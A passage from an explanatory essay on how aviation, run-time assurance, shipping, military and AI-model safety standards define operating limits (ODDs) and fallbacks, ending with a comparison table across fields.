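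The standard lets manufacturers weigh the remaining risk against the medical benefit. This is easier to justify for a patient, who receives the benefit and bears most of the risk, than for a pedestrian, who may gain nothing from a passing robotaxi.

### Aviation: limits in place of traceability

EASA's guidance on machine learning in aviation uses two sets of operating limits. The operational domain applies to the whole system, and the ODD applies to the "AI constituent", the part that contains the model. For an automatic landing system, the operational domain might be clear daylight at twenty approved airports. The ODD of its runway detector might also include limits on the brightness of the image and how large the runway appears in it.

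These limits have a bigger role in aviation than in the road standards. Aircraft certification normally relies on engineers tracing source code to the requirements it fulfils. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee writing aviation's machine-learning standard, explains that a trained model breaks this link because people cannot directly understand its design. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of EASA's latest draft guidance, reports that the agency uses the two domains as a "proxy" for traceability. Even if an assessor cannot work out why the model gave an answer, they can check whether it did so within the declared limits.

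Developers therefore need evidence from the whole ODD. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) says that EASA's guidelines require them to show complete coverage of it. This quickly becomes difficult as the number of attributes grows. If engineers divide each of six attributes into ten ranges, there are a million combinations, and testing one per second would take about 12 days. With twelve attributes there are a trillion combinations, and testing them at the same rate would take more than 31,000 years, so developers need a way to group combinations or rule them out. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) adds that EASA gives developers no further guidance on how to define either domain.

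In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed extending its guidance to "advanced automation", in which the human is remote or absent. According to mefby, the draft allows an independent "operational oversight system" to replace a human monitor. This comes close to making a machine responsible for enforcing the operating limits. Independence matters because an oversight system that relied on the same camera as the model could fail along with it.

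The draft would also apply a limited form of positive risk balance. If an AI system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, its developer could qualify for an assurance requirement one level lower, and so need less evidence. This reduction would not be available where a failure would be catastrophic.

In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what the system should not be used for and whether the human's expected role is realistic in abnormal operations. A safety case that relies on a pilot taking over within two seconds would probably be hard to defend on the second question.

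None of this guidance is binding yet. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal in 2026 would apply these specifications to particular areas of aviation.

The industry's own standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is also unfinished. A committee from SAE and EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, has worked on AI since 2019. An early ballot of the draft drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

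The draft's first edition deliberately covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. It also excludes the most dangerous functions, those that need either of the two strictest of aviation's five assurance levels, so it cannot yet support a fully learned autopilot whose failure could destroy an aircraft. Human factors are outside its scope too, although a pilot may have to notice when a model leaves its ODD.

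### How a simple monitor can protect a complex function

Another approach, called run-time assurance, is to let the complex software make mistakes but stop it before they become dangerous. The standards organisation ASTM (2021) describes this method in standard F3269. NASA traces the standard to its own research on small drones between 2015 and 2017. ASTM published the first version in October 2017.

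The standard calls the software that needs supervision the "complex function". This could be a learned autopilot that engineers cannot fully verify. Simpler components surround it and decide whether its output reaches the controls. ASTM includes ground collision avoidance as an example, and a drone version could work like this:

1. Sensors measure the drone's height and speed, and an input manager prepares these data for the other components.
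2. The autopilot issues a command, such as "descend".
3. A safety monitor calculates whether the drone still has enough height to recover.
4. If it does, a switch passes the autopilot's command to the controls. If not, the switch disconnects the autopilot and connects a recovery function.
5. The recovery function stops the descent and climbs, following simple rules that engineers have verified.

The monitor has to act before the drone runs out of room. For flat ground, the minimum height at which recovery must begin is roughly

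h = v × t + v² / (2a) + m

Here v is the speed of descent, t is the delay before the recovery takes effect, a is the upward acceleration, and m is a margin for errors and obstacles. Suppose the drone descends at 10 metres per second, the delay is half a second, the acceleration is 5 metres per second squared and the margin is 15 metres. Recovery must begin at a height of 30 metres. At 20 metres per second it must begin at 65 metres, and if the delay also rises to two seconds, at 95 metres. A slow monitor therefore has to interrupt the autopilot sooner, which causes more unnecessary interruptions.

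The monitor responds when the drone gets too low, whether smoke interfered with the camera or the autopilot learned something wrong in training. Because the response does not depend on the cause, the design is one of the best available protections against conditions that nobody listed. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) accepts that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, and relies on the surrounding architecture to keep that behavior from affecting safety.

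The evidence can then focus on a few simple components. AI Standards Hub's *ASTM F 3269* states that the run-time assurance components must meet the assurance level set by a safety assessment. Meeting a strict level is much easier for a height calculation than for a neural network with millions of learned values. However, the monitor may let the drone hit the ground if the height sensor is wrong, and a recovery climb can fail if there is a bridge overhead.

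The method is harder to apply to a robotaxi. A drone can measure its height with a fairly simple sensor, but no equally simple sensor on the Cruise robotaxi could have located the pedestrian after the crash. The drone can also usually recover by climbing into empty air, whereas a car that stops may still be in danger or in the way.

Some road hazards do fit the design. A monitor could use the same formula, with braking in place of climbing, to slow the car whenever the car could not stop within the distance it can see clearly. Developers would still need a reliable way to measure that distance. A blocked fire engine would not trigger this monitor.

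### Ships: a duty to detect the boundary

Shipping has the clearest duty to recognise operating limits. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which covers ships that can operate autonomously or by remote control. The code uses "operational envelope" for the capabilities and limits of the whole ship, and "ODD" for those of each system on it. Under the code, an autonomous or remotely operated system should be "able to detect whether its current state of operation meets the ODD".

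The code's ODD also includes internal events, such as a failed or degraded component. An ODD of this kind would cover the robotaxi's dirty laser scanner, which the standard format for cars can leave out. The code then distinguishes between a problem with one system and a problem for the whole ship. Suppose an autonomous cargo ship uses cameras and radar to watch for other vessels:

| State or response | Meaning in the code | Example |
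|---|---|---|
| Degraded state | One system has left its ODD, but the ship is still within its envelope | Fog blinds the cameras, but the radar is enough |
| Fallback state | The ship cannot stay within its envelope and enters a predefined state | The radar also fails, so the ship slows down and holds its position |
| Unsafe state | The ship is outside its envelope but not in a fallback state, with the potential to cause an accident | The ship sails on at full speed |
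| Contingency plan | The ship's situation has gone beyond its predefined fallback states | A strong current carries the ship towards rocks, and the crew or remote staff call for tugs |

The road standards would benefit from a term like "unsafe state". It would apply to a robotaxi that keeps driving through a storm because it has not detected that it left its ODD, whether or not anything has broken. The term describes the dangerous situation, not the monitor's failure, so developers would still need a separate term for a missed exit.

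The rules for fallback states are also stricter than SAE's definition of a minimal risk condition. A fallback should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, and should not create an intolerable risk itself. Holding position in a narrow channel, for example, might be unacceptable if it endangered other ships. Developers should be able to test the fallback, and the ship should have more than one independent fallback if the risk assessment requires it.

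The code has some of the same weaknesses as the road rules. Fallback states address failures and conditions that designers identified beforehand, so they may not suit unforeseen ones. The terms also overlap, since another chapter describes a fallback state as operation at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state. The code does not specify how reliably a system should detect that it has left its ODD.

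The master has traditionally enforced a ship's limits, and the code keeps this role. Every ship must have a human master, aboard or ashore, who has the means to intervene. Crew and remote operators should always be prepared to take over. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, which is based on a late draft of the code, argues that this seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship and doubts that any function could be completely autonomous in practice.

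Keeping a human in charge is more realistic at sea than on a motorway, because there is often more time to act. A ship travelling at 12 knots takes about 27 minutes to cover 10 kilometres, so an operator who learned of a problem at that distance could study the situation before acting. At the same speed in a harbour, with a quay 500 metres ahead, the operator would have only about 80 seconds. A ship that lost its connection would also have to manage without the operator. If a security incident cuts communications, for example, the code expects the ship to enter a fallback state and stay there until staff restore secure control.

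The code has applied since 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026) explains that it covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more and excludes warships. Countries will now collect experience with it. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) expects a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), some delegations wanted effective human oversight in every mode of operation, and others warned that many developing countries lack the expertise to supervise these ships. The trial period should show whether operators can take over in time.

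### Military systems: who accepts the risk

MIL-STD-882E, the US Department of Defense's standard for system safety, has no direct equivalent of the ODD, but it defines a system as people, equipment and other resources that perform a function "within a stated environment". Engineers rate each hazard by the severity and probability of the accident, or "mishap", it could cause. Before people, equipment or the environment are exposed to the hazard, an official must accept the remaining risk, and higher risks require more senior officials. For serious and high risks, a representative of the system's users must also agree.

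This arrangement makes responsibility much clearer than in UL 4600, where the developer's safety case determines the acceptable risk. However, the official accepts the risk assuming a particular environment. Suppose an official approves a drone for winds of up to 40 km/h, where engineers expect one crash per 100,000 hours. If the wind reaches 60 km/h and the rate rises to one per 1,000 hours, the drone is operating at a hundred times the risk the official accepted. Traditionally, the operator and commander have to notice when this happens.

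MIL-STD-882E does account for autonomy in another way, by placing software in a higher control category if it controls dangerous hardware and nobody could intervene in time to prevent a mishap. The most severe hazards in that category call for the most rigorous analysis and testing, but this does not require the software to detect when it has left its intended operating conditions.

It may also be wrong for a military system to enforce every limit automatically. The National Academies point out that society tolerates different levels of risk for the same aircraft in civilian and military use. A commander might knowingly fly the drone in a 60 km/h wind to find a wounded soldier. If the limit kept the drone on the ground, the soldier could die. It might be better for the drone to detect and report the breach, and to leave the decision to someone with the authority to accept the higher risk.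 Developers and the military would still have to agree beforehand on what the drone should do if it loses contact.

### What counts as an environment for a large AI model

Weather and road type, which an ODD can specify for a vehicle, don't apply to large AI models such as those behind chatbots. Developers of these models have still borrowed the safety case from engineering. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) set out early versions. The second paper keeps the traditional limit of a safety case to a given operational context.

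That context could include who uses the model, for what purpose, in which language, and with what other software. Users decide much of this after release. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, contrast general models, which hold open-ended conversations on almost any subject, with nuclear power, where engineers could specify the boundaries of a largely closed system. They still treat safety as dependent on context, including how well a system performs "within and beyond the defined context". A developer therefore needs to define a context for a model that appeals to users mainly because it has so few limits.

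One solution is to define the environment for each application instead of for the model. EASA's draft guidance takes this route, according to mefby. It covers large language models but considers artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system that could do almost anything, impossible to certify at present. An airline might use a language model only to summarise maintenance reports, with this condition:

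S = (user = approved mechanic) ∧ (task = summarise a report) ∧ (aircraft type is on the approved list)

Ordinary software can check the mechanic's login and the aircraft type. The task is harder to check, because a mechanic could paste in a report and ask whether the aircraft is safe to fly. Recognising that this request falls outside the intended operating conditions requires interpreting it, probably with another learned model that has its own errors.

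Some of the context may also be missing from the input. Suppose a company approves a chatbot to answer questions about medicine for adults. Someone asks for the usual dose of a painkiller without mentioning that it is for a child. If x is the text of the question, a monitor that sees only x must give the same score in both cases:

s(x, asked for an adult) = s(x, asked for a child)

No improvement to the monitor can separate two identical inputs, and statistical detectors would not help because the question is ordinary. But a chatbot, unlike a robotaxi in smoke, can ask the user for more information. Asking "How old is the patient?" could tell the two cases apart if the user answers correctly.

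The chatbot also needs a fallback. It could decline to answer or refer the user to a pharmacist, which is roughly equivalent to stopping the car. But a refusal could delay help in an emergency, and a model that is moving a company's customer records to a new database could lose some of them if it stops halfway through. The model's developers would need to plan how it should finish or undo the work safely, just as a robotaxi company needs a plan for getting a stopped car out of the way.

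Another solution is to make a claim that depends less on the environment. For example, Clymer and colleagues describe the argument that a model lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe. If this is true for every user and every set of tools, it matters much less where people use the model. The claim resembles Koopman and Widen's definition of a safety case, which does not mention the environment. However, testers can try only some of the possible tools and tasks, and the argument gets weaker as models become more capable. It also does not cover lesser harms, such as the wrong dose for a child.

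*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) covers both narrow and general-purpose AI. It keeps the traditional emphasis on context but also considers the dangerous capabilities of the most advanced models and the open settings in which companies use them. This suggests that the model's developer could write the part of the safety case on what the model can do, and the company that builds an application could write the part on who will use it and how. The safety case would need both parts, because the developer may not know about the application and the company may not know how the model behaves outside the tests it has run.

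There is also less agreement than in engineering about which harms a safety case should cover. Fearnley and Habli show that "AI safety" has expanded from injury, property damage and environmental damage to include systemic injustice, existential risk and milder effects on mental wellbeing. They do not judge whether this is progress overall. Each added harm may require a safety case to set different limits. A chatbot that is acceptable for general conversation might be unsuitable for someone in distress, even if every fact it gives is correct.

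### Whether dynamic safety cases solve this

If nobody can fully describe the environment at release, developers could update the description later. *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with software that links a model's safety claims to current evidence. The paper borrows safety performance indicators from the automated vehicle industry and applies the method to a template for arguments about a model's cyber capabilities.

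Suppose a bank claims that no more than 1 in 1,000 conversations with its chatbot involve medical advice, but reviewers find 30 in a sample of 10,000. The rate is three times the limit, so the bank can investigate and change the chatbot or the claim. It may discover that customers have started asking the chatbot about health insurance, which the bank would not have known before release.

But the bank could find the problem only because it had already decided to count medical conversations. If customers began to use the chatbot for legal advice, this indicator would not change. It would help if reviewers labeled every unexpected subject "other" and watched for an increase, but they would still have to decide which subjects were acceptable. A weekly sample also cannot prevent harm in a current conversation. And a developer that lets people download a model may receive no data about how they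 use it and cannot withdraw every copy.

Dynamic safety cases can therefore update a description of the environment but cannot supply the first one. For now, the most workable approach is probably to set limits for each application, check those that software can measure, and use indicators to find unexpected uses. This works reasonably well for the airline's maintenance tool but is much less convincing for a model that anyone can use for any purpose.

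The table compares these fields with road vehicles. The fallbacks are examples, since the right response depends on the system and the situation.

| Field | Closest term to the ODD | Who traditionally enforces it | What the system must do instead | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | Operational design domain (ODD) | Driver | Detect an ODD exit | Slow down, pull over or stop |
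| Medical devices | Intended use | Doctor, nurse or patient | Detect unsuitable patients or unreliable readings | Preset dose and an alarm |
| Aircraft | Operational domain, with an ODD for the AI constituent | Pilot | Detect a limit early enough to recover | Switch to a verified recovery function |
| Ships | Operational envelope, with an ODD for each system | Master | Detect whether each system meets its ODD | Slow down and hold position |
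| Military systems | Stated environment | Operator and commander | Detect and report conditions beyond the accepted risk | Wait for a decision, or follow an agreed plan if contact fails |
| Large AI models | Operational context, often loosely defined | User and the company that provides the application | Recognise a use outside the approved application | Ask a question, decline or refer the user to a person |
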